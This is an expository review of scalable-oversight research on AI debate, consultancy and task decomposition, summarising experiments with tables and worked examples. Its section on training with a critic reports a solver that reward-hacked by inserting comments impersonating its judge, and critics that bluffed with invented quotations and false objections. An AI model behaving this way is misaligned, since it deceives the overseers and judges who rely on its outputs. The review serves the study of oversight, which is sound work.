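In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and a second model that had not read the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates ran for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, or 300 for a consultant. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, and language models also served as judges.

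The next table shows the accuracies from both studies. The figures for people who read the whole story are estimates, since neither study measured them directly.

| Debaters and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
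| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, model judge (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debate did not beat consultancy when GPT-4 argued, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. As a consultant defending a wrong answer, GPT-4 fooled judges 13% of the time, while human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore depends partly on how well the consultant misleads. Likewise, as Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, judges became more accurate with debates and less accurate with consultants.

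### What a verified quotation guarantees

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program compares each quotation with the story, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and labels it verified if the words match exactly. The researchers tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater could invent a scene that supports the wrong answer, and a judge who cannot read the story would have no way to find out.

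The check does not prevent misleading quotations. If a character says "I never claimed that he stole it", a debater could quote only "he stole it" and the program would verify the quotation. The judge would then need the opponent to quote the rest of the sentence. Because the program ignores punctuation, it would also verify "He stole it." when the character had asked "He stole it?"

Judges relied heavily on the quotations. Of the 16 human judges who gave feedback partway through the study, 13 said they mostly used quotations to decide. Khan and colleagues also found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate when it saw only the arguments than when it saw both arguments and quotations. It was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, apparently because free text helps the debater with the wrong answer more than the debater with the right one.

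### Why debate helped in one design and not the other

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why their result differed from the results of Parrish and colleagues. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect that the opponent would get another chance to expose a lie. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also depended entirely on the debaters for information about the story, while judges who could skim it might have learned more from skimming than from the arguments.

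Later results count against the first two explanations. In Khan and colleagues' study, people were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also found that a model judge was as accurate after one turn as after two. Length might still matter for human judges, since both tests of length used model judges. But the size of the gap between judge and debaters seems the most likely of the three.

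The studies also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared it with a judge who already had quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues compared it with a judge who heard only one side, and that side argued for the wrong answer half the time. The second judge is much easier to improve on. The results from the two designs agree more than their headline findings suggest. Parrish and colleagues' judges did better with quotations from both sides, but adding the arguments did not improve their results further, and Khan and colleagues' model judge did best with quotations alone. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested people with quotations alone, so we don't know whether the arguments helped human judges who could not see the story.

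### Training models to win debates

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by choosing among the arguments the debaters wrote. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained the debater, a small model called Llama 3 8B. They first trained it on transcripts of earlier debates, then had it debate a copy of itself. At each of its turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each one and recorded the judge's final confidence in the answer the model was defending. They then trained the model to be more likely to write the kind of speech that had left the judge more confident. The researchers never told the model which answers were correct during this self-play training.

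The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from the two earlier hidden-text studies. Before this training, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

Self-play training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67% and made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions. Training a consultant the same way made it more convincing but did not improve the judge's accuracy. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, though that trend was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of what it quoted had already appeared in its first.

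Arnesen and colleagues also separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal. The judge was right 68% of the time after an ordinary consultancy. Its accuracy was 72% when it judged two consultancies separately, one for each answer, and the researchers averaged its verdicts. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together, though neither consultant had seen the other's, and to 77% after a full debate, in which each side could reply to the other. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for 7 of the 9 points between ordinary consultancy and debate. The other 2 may come from the replies or from the debaters' having trained against an opponent.

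Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that replies affected the judge's decisions. This is a problem for the original argument for debate, which depends on each debater exposing flaws in the other's case. The debaters in that study may have been too weak to write good replies, since they were based on Llama 3 8B, a small model even in 2024.

### The objection that debate only retrieves evidence

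If judges mostly need the right quotation, these experiments may mainly measure whether debaters can find it. A judge could then do better by reading the story. Khan and colleagues' model judge was right 92.5% of the time with the whole story, compared with 75.6% after a debate. Debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between judging with no help and judging with the text. Only the rules of the experiment kept the model from reading the story during debates.

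A judge could also reach the reported accuracies without any skill at weighing arguments. Suppose she is always right if somebody has quoted the decisive passage and guesses between the two answers otherwise. If the debaters quote that passage in a share *r* of debates, her accuracy is

*r* + (1 − *r*)/2.

A judge who answers correctly when the debaters quote the decisive passage, and guesses between two answers when they don't, would score 88%, like Khan and colleagues' human judges, if the debaters quoted it 76% of the time. She would score 76%, like their model judge, if they quoted it about half the time.

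The errors in the transcripts fit this account. The debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, and in 46% of those that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study. After consultancies, wrong verdicts most often occurred because the judge could not get the consultant to reveal the key passage.

But finding evidence is useful when an evaluator can't read everything. Khan and colleagues' human judges read at most 900 words of debate instead of a whole story, and came close to the accuracy of careful readers. A consultant can hide a passage, but in a debate the opponent will look for it. Debaters may also reveal evidence without quoting it. In the question about the alien ship, the best reply to the bounty-hunter theory is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but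 a judge who can't search the story can still reason that the opponent would have quoted a mention if there were one.

This reasoning works only if the opponent would have found the passage. Khan and colleagues used stories of about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and gave the debaters the full text. They leave open how well their method would work if the evidence were scattered across a scientific literature.

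### Other advantages that debaters can have

A debater can have advantages over a judge other than access to a text. Khan and colleagues tried three set-ups with the models of the time.

| Set-up | Example | What debate has to beat | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-asymmetric | The same model debates and judges, but only the debaters see the text | Consultancy | Debate helped |
| Capability-asymmetric | A stronger model debates and a weaker one judges | The weaker model on its own | Debate did not help |
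| Symmetric | The same model debates and judges with the same information | The model on its own | Debate did worse on nine of ten benchmarks |

In the information-asymmetric set-up, the judge lacks knowledge that the debaters have. In the capability-asymmetric set-up, the judge usually has both less knowledge and weaker reasoning than the debaters. Khan and colleagues suspect that reasoning was the obstacle in the second case, because the judge, Claude 2, seemed unable to weigh the arguments of two GPT-4 debaters. In the symmetric set-up, the judge could ignore the debate and rely on what it already knew. GPQA's science questions were hard enough to prevent that, but the debaters also did not know enough to argue well.

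Models also tended to give up when the researchers told them to defend a wrong answer to a factual or mathematical question, probably because their training had rewarded honesty. This happened less with stories, which are long enough to contain something quotable for either side. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate experiments partly for this reason. That makes sense for studying debate where it works, but it makes success on QuALITY weaker evidence that debate would work elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues found mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters, which also suggests that success on QuALITY may not carry over to other settings.

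### A story is easier to quote than a discipline

Researchers hide the text so that the judge can stand in for someone who knows less than the AI system they are overseeing. The judges in these experiments did know less, but they would have understood any passage of the story as soon as they saw it. Someone who is new to a whole field often would not understand a passage from a text in that field so quickly.

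Suppose a layperson must judge whether a signed contract to sell a house for £1 can be binding in English law. The law requires each side to give something in return, which lawyers call consideration. One debater quotes a textbook as saying that "consideration must be sufficient" and argues that £1 is not enough for a house. The other debater quotes the rest of the sentence, "but need not be adequate", and explains that "sufficient" means only that the law recognises the payment as having some value. The second debater is right, so the price does not make the contract invalid.

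A program would verify both quotations. But the layperson has to choose between two readings of the word "sufficient", and the wrong one is closer to its everyday meaning. A quoted definition would help, but it may contain other terms that she doesn't know, and the debater with the wrong answer can misread those too. A story rarely causes this problem, because most of its words have their ordinary meanings.

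Some expertise is also hard to put into any passage. Michael and colleagues cite expert intuition, knowledge of a language and practical know-how, which people build up from many cases and may be unable to explain briefly. Khan and colleagues make a similar point about facts that a model has absorbed in training and cannot trace to a source. Even for the stories, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong.

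The judges also had no reason to hold a false belief about a story they had never heard of. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. An evaluator in medicine or law may well hold a false belief about the subject.

Hiding a text is a better imitation of an evaluator who has the right training but not the right document, such as a pharmacist who has not seen a patient's records or an accountant who has not seen a company's ledgers. If a debater quotes the line of the record listing valproate, the pharmacist will immediately know what it means for a plan that includes meropenem.

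An experimenter can test whether judges lack only the source text or something more by giving some of them the whole source. On the QuALITY stories, this raised a model judge's accuracy from 48% to 92.5%, so the judge had lacked little besides the text. By contrast, access to the whole web did little to help people from other fields answer GPQA's questions.

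## Does debate help a judge who is shown everything?

Debate has helped less consistently in experiments where the judge sees everything the debaters see than in those where a text is hidden from her. Debaters who have read a hidden story can tell the judge what is in it. If she has the same question, answers and text as they do, they can help her only by knowing more about the subject or by reasoning better. This is closer to the position of someone overseeing a more capable AI system, since the system's advantage will rarely be a document that the overseer isn't allowed to open.

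### Nine tasks with different gaps

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in 2024. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made each question a choice between a right and a wrong answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The judges were Gemma 7B, which was by far the weakest, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Far stronger models now exist, so the differences between tasks matter more than how well any one model did.

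The next table groups the nine tasks by what a weak judge would lack. The grouping is approximate because most exam questions require both knowledge and reasoning.

| Task | What the judge chooses between | What a weak judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, BoolQ, GPQA with an expert's explanation | Answers to a question about a text that only the debaters can read | Mostly the text |
| TruthfulQA | Answers to a question that many people get wrong | Mostly knowledge |
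| MMLU, GPQA | Answers to an exam question | Knowledge and reasoning |
| MMMU | Answers to a university-level question with an image | Knowledge and reasoning |
| GSM8K | Two short programs for a school arithmetic problem | Mostly reasoning |
| PrOntoQA | Two chains of deductions from stated rules | Reasoning |

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline. The harder test is whether a judge does better with a debate than when answering alone. The next table shows the results for the text-only tasks.

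| Judge | Debaters had a hidden text | Judge had the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5's gain in the right-hand column was barely statistically significant. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference.

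These comparisons pool five tasks in the right-hand column, some of which depend on knowledge and others on reasoning, so the transcripts are more revealing. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, half from TruthfulQA and half from PrOntoQA. A PrOntoQA puzzle might include the premises that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, followed by a question about Fae, who is a cat. One answer is a correct chain of deductions and the other is the same chain with "is" and "is not" swapped, so a judge needs no outside knowledge to tell them apart.

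In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error. The debater with the right answer had often pointed out the flaw in the other debater's reasoning, but the judge didn't use the correction. Only one of the 12 TruthfulQA errors was a logical error by the judge. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer had interpreted it in their own favor.

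Kenton and colleagues picked debates that the judge got wrong, so the transcripts can't be used to estimate how often a debater's correction worked. But they show that a judge can have every fact, be told where the flaw is, and still reach the wrong verdict. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to make them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. They also suggest that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained mainly to answer questions directly.

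They also tested letting the AI pick the answer it defends. When it argued alone, a setup called open consultancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the right answer to 84% of the text questions without a hidden article. Judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall, on these questions, the strongest judge was about as accurate with the opponent as without, and the weaker judges were less accurate with the opponent. A developer training a model might still prefer debate, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

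### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) changes how the debaters get their positions. One copy of a model writes an answer, and another copy, the critic, reads it and may agree or disagree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and both sets of arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct. In the baseline, a form of open consultancy, the model defends its own answer without a critic. This baseline is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy, because the consultant never has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

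The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle requires working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The judge needs little specialist knowledge for either task, so most of its errors probably come from reasoning gaps.

Elasky and colleagues score the judge with a measure called macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves almost everything. The F1 score for a category is

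F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*),

where *h* is the number of answers the judge rightly put in the category, *f* the number it wrongly put there, and *m* the number it should have put there but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 70 out of 100 answers are correct. A judge who approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge who approves 65 of the correct answers and rejects 20 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and a macro-F1 of 0.81.

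The next table shows how much higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy for five pairs of models, on a 100-point scale. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a reviewed sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
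| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, consultancy did better and the gain fell to 7.3 points. The last two gains are too small to distinguish from chance. For the three pairs that benefited, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and barely changed its rejection rate for correct answers.

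A critic might help with a reasoning gap by finding a test case that the judge missed. Suppose a program should find the largest sum of any run of one or more neighbouring numbers in a list, but starts with a "best so far" of zero. For the list −3, −1, it returns 0 instead of −1. A judge who knows all about such programs might read this one several times without thinking of a list that contains only negative numbers. If the critic suggests that list, the judge can trace the program in a few steps and see that it fails. The critic has found the failing case without teaching the judge anything new about programming.

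Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it. Both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited, and neither held for the other two, so we can't tell from these five pairs whether both are needed or one would be enough.

The gains could also have come from the judge simply adopting the critic's verdict, since the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own for each pair that benefited. The review of the judges' reasoning is evidence against crude copying, but a judge who works through the problem and still always agrees with the critic is no more accurate than the critic. A judge who copies a critic that is right 85% of the time will score 85%, but would score 15% if that critic began to report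 the opposite of what it believed. The critics in this experiment were free to agree and weren't trained to mislead the judge, so the results don't show how well the judges would have resisted a critic that was.

Debate's gain over consultancy also shrinks as the judge improves. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pair with a model as large as the critic, the score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81. The score with debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

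Rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Developers who want only the judge's verdict could therefore skip the later rounds.

### People who begin with a false belief

Kenton and colleagues used models as judges, as did Elasky and colleagues. In an experiment published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues also recruited people, about half of whom began with a false belief. The pairs of true and false statements covered ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. One pair concerns whether US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic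 airliners never existed is more likely to choose the second, false answer. Choosing correctly requires knowledge but not a long chain of reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges had no source text, so they could not verify anything the debaters said. The 507 human judges were split across five set-ups, including debate, consultancy and group discussion. The next table shows how often judges chose the true statement before and after hearing the arguments. The models in this table received no instructions about what to believe.

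| Judge and format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people with debate and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the fall for Gemma. The other changes could be due to chance.

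The result for people is encouraging but weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The percentages match 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. If the group did have 92 people, the margin of error on the final figure is about ten points either way, so these judges may have done no better after the debate than by guessing between two statements. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, probably partly by chance. People who start low by chance tend to improve on a second attempt even if they learn nothing, so some of the gain may not come from the debate.

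Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading one debate helped people answer a related question about the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, a difference that could easily be chance. More confident people were right more often. Among those who had read a debate on the question itself, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence in their final answer at least 75 out of 100. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

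Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The model judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, since most were right more than 80% of the time at the start, so the debaters had little to teach them. The human judges knew much less. The researchers also instructed models to hold a false belief. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. A model that knows the facts and is told to believe otherwise is an odd substitute for a person with a misconception, and it may simply be following its instructions.

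Salman Rahman and colleagues asked a similar question in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). According to Carro and colleagues, who modelled part of their design on it, that experiment also divided judges by whether their initial beliefs were true, but had each person judge several debates instead of one. Debate helped people in both experiments, and helped them more in the newer one. Rahman and colleagues found that models told to adopt a human persona judged better than both people and ordinary models, while the models that Carro and colleagues gave beliefs were about as accurate as people. Carro and colleagues think this difference may depend on how far the instructions override what a model knows.

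### Training with a critic

In all of these experiments, the judge's verdict was the end of the matter. In training, the model learns from the verdicts, and it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. This is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a Google DeepMind team published in August 2026, tests whether a critic can prevent it. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters.)

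The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard school-competition mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct and stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the trained model also learned to act as a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique for the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The model's reward for solving was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and its reward for criticising was the remaining share. The team checked the answers against a key to measure progress, but did not use the key in either form of training.

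In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all of its solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Neither missing knowledge nor limited reasoning fully describes this failure, since a comment in the judge's own voice can fool it no matter what it knows.

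With the critic, the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones stayed about the same for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the team trained the model directly on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result because most work that needs a judge has no answer key, and without one developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and stop training.

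The team had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher when the judge voted against the solver, so it eventually stopped conceding and began to quibble about the wording of problems. When its critiques had no length limit, they grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The team thinks debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

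The team repeated the training with a weakened judge, which kept its knowledge but could not reason step by step or write long replies. This judge did worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the solver could reply to the critic. With that reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge. Replies may therefore help mainly when the judge reasons poorly, although they didn't help the small judges that Elasky and colleagues tested without training.

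However, the critic that trained with the weakened judge mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. The solver still improved, perhaps because the critic also caught real copying mistakes, but the judge was not really following a careful argument.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes two other experiments from 2026 that had less favourable results. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with false objections. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating several arguments and choosing the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic better at winning added little.

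### Passing on a fact and passing on an inference

The evidence so far suggests that debate is better at passing on facts than at extending a judge's reasoning. In 2024, debate helped most judges when the debaters had a text to quote, but made little difference when the debaters' only advantage was greater knowledge or better reasoning. Debate also helped the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment, who needed facts. In the PrOntoQA debates, the judge had to follow a deduction and often failed, even after a debater had pointed out the flaw.

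The DeepMind team also found it hard to teach a critic to convey a correct judgement. In a separate run, they trained the critic with the answer key. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but it improved only slowly when its task was to bring the judge to the right verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may often have been unable to follow a sound argument well enough to change its mind.

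In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern when they gave models of different abilities separate chess-style ratings as debaters and judges. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters, and the results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA. If the judge's strength matters more than the debaters', a stronger debater cannot do much of the judge's reasoning for it.

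The main evidence against this view comes from code and puzzles, where judges had all the information they needed and a critic still raised their scores substantially. The baseline does not explain this gain, because Elasky and colleagues also compared a judge who saw only the answer with one who also saw the critic's opening, and the second scored 14 to 18.5 points higher for the three pairs that benefited.

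Debate may close a reasoning gap when the debater's point leaves the judge with a check it can do, and help little otherwise. This could explain most of the difference between the tasks. A critic can show that a program is wrong by naming one input on which it fails, or that a puzzle solution is wrong by pointing to one example grid where it breaks the rule. Finding the error takes a long search, but checking it takes a few steps, so a judge who can take those steps doesn't need to do the search. This would also explain why a single critique was enough. In a PrOntoQA debate, the critic can point to a bad deduction, but the judge must still work out which of two opposite statements follows from the rules, a step short enough for a person but too hard for the judge.

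However, other differences between the experiments could each account for some of the gain. Elasky and colleagues used much stronger models than those from 2024, and their judges had to accept or reject one answer instead of choosing between two. Their critics also did not have to argue for anything they judged false.

Expert-level questions rarely allow such short checks. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the similar benchmark SuperGPQA, with judges weaker than the models advising them. Judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate. Jiang and colleagues analyse cases in which two advisers begin with different answers, one of them correct, so a judge choosing between them at random would be right half the time.

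Their alternative lets the advisers change their minds. In each round, the two models look for the specific claim their disagreement depends on, examine the evidence, and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. The judge then sees the discussion and usually accepts an answer the advisers agree on. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method. But Jiang and colleagues' analysis implies that when the advisers usually end up agreeing, the result depends mostly on them and very little on the judge. Two advisers who share a mistake, or who both want to mislead the judge, would also agree. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers reason reliably and follow their instructions, but an overseer would need to find out whether they do.

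## Can a long inference be checked in small steps?

The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested seem to have helped by reducing the judge's task to a check it could do in a few steps. Decomposition aims to split an entire judgement into checks of that size. If it works, each evaluator looks at only one small piece, and nobody has to keep a fifty-step derivation in mind.

### Training a model on its own helpers

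Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question that is too hard for her into smaller ones. Copies of an AI model answer these, and she combines their answers. The model then learns to produce her combined answers directly. She can then use copies of the improved model to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

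At the start, the model answers at random and is no help, so it learns to answer only the questions the evaluator can answer alone. If all goes well, the final model gives roughly the answers that a very large team of copies of her would give, without having to work through each question the way the team would.

One example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. A person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and construction splits further into finding similar projects and looking up what they cost. To combine the answers, she has to make value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable, and the model should learn these from her.

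Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item ends up after, for example, 32 applications. This splits into where the item is after 16 applications and where it goes from there after another 16. Five halvings lead to a single application, whose result the rule gives directly. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split or combine questions, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training.

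However, Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can split real tasks, because a program did the splitting. Ought, a non-profit research group, set out to test this. Its hypothesis, which it called factored cognition, was that people can solve complex problems by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained pieces. A piece is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing what the larger problem is.

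### Checking a whole tree or one path

Suppose an AI system reports that 312 of 1,000 passages in a hospital's records mention a seizure. To check this by decomposition, evaluators first read one passage each and note whether it mentions a seizure. Others add up these results ten at a time, which gives 100 subtotals. A third group adds the subtotals ten at a time, and one last person adds the ten resulting figures. This takes 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111 easy judgements.

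With two opposing AI systems, a judge can check the total with four judgements. The first system claims that 312 of the 1,000 passages mention a seizure and gives a figure for each block of 100. The second says that the total is wrong. The judge checks that the ten figures add up to 312. If they do and the total is still wrong, at least one of the figures must be wrong, so the second system has to name one. The first system then splits that block into ten groups of ten and gives a figure for each, the judge checks the sum again, and the second system names a group. The first system lists which passages in that group mention a seizure, the judge checks that their number matches the group's figure, and the second system names a passage it disputes, which the judge reads.

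An evaluator who gets 98% of single judgements right would make about 22 mistakes on the whole tree, but she would have a 92% chance of getting all four judgements right.

Beth Barnes, who used to work on debate at OpenAI, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that a judge can learn something about the whole tree from one path because the opponent has searched the rest of it for a flaw. If the opponent cannot find the wrong passage, or prefers the false total, the judge learns very little from the four judgements. Some long arguments contain an error that neither side can find, and debate has no easy way to handle them.

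This example also makes splitting look easier than it usually is, because a total depends only on its parts and it is obvious how to divide 1,000 passages into groups.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought (2020) tried decomposition on a task with no such formula. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second expert picked quotations that undermined each step.

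Other participants then judged single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Some judged how likely the main claim was if all the smaller claims were true, and others judged how likely a smaller claim was given the quotations. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
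|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

In the last row, judges who never saw a whole argument rejected 24 of 25 false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought chose the rules for accepting a step after seeing the data, separately for each row, so that few false claims would pass. Under a different rule, accuracy in the last row fell to 59%. The results don't show whether the extra layer of smaller claims helped.

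Some of the errors came from judgements that depend on the whole text. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". Remarks scattered through the review make it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation could show it. Other reviews described at length what made a film good without saying that it was good, so the experts struggled to support a true claim with a few quotations.

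Judges also missed gaps between steps. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. Together they seemed to prove the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its politics. The second expert could object only with quotations, and no quotation can show that evidence is missing. The plan to raise the valproate dose had the same weakness, because each quotation was accurate and the error came from combining them.

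Small errors also add up. Arguments here average 4.2 steps, so if judges accept each sound step 81% of the time, they will accept only about 41% of sound arguments. This is close to the 10 out of 24 in the last row of the table. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version in their puzzles, where accuracy fell slightly with each added layer because an answer at one layer depends on several correct answers from the layer below.

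The usual reply is to have several judges vote on each step, which removes random mistakes but not a bias that most of the judges share. Ought's judges varied widely, so voting should help, but they also tended to believe whatever claim they were shown, and voting wouldn't correct that. Ought suggested deeper trees, simpler steps, and letting the second expert explain objections in words, but had not yet tested these changes.

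### Ten minutes each

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an earlier Ought experiment that tested whether people can solve a problem in small pieces, which is harder than checking a finished argument. In 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on puzzles that need both mathematics and code. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and the program to somebody who had seen none of the earlier work.

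The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes, but they did not run a careful comparison. The players were also new to this way of working and spread thinly over the problems.

The notes often took more time than they saved. One player recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read the problem and the earlier attempts, and made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

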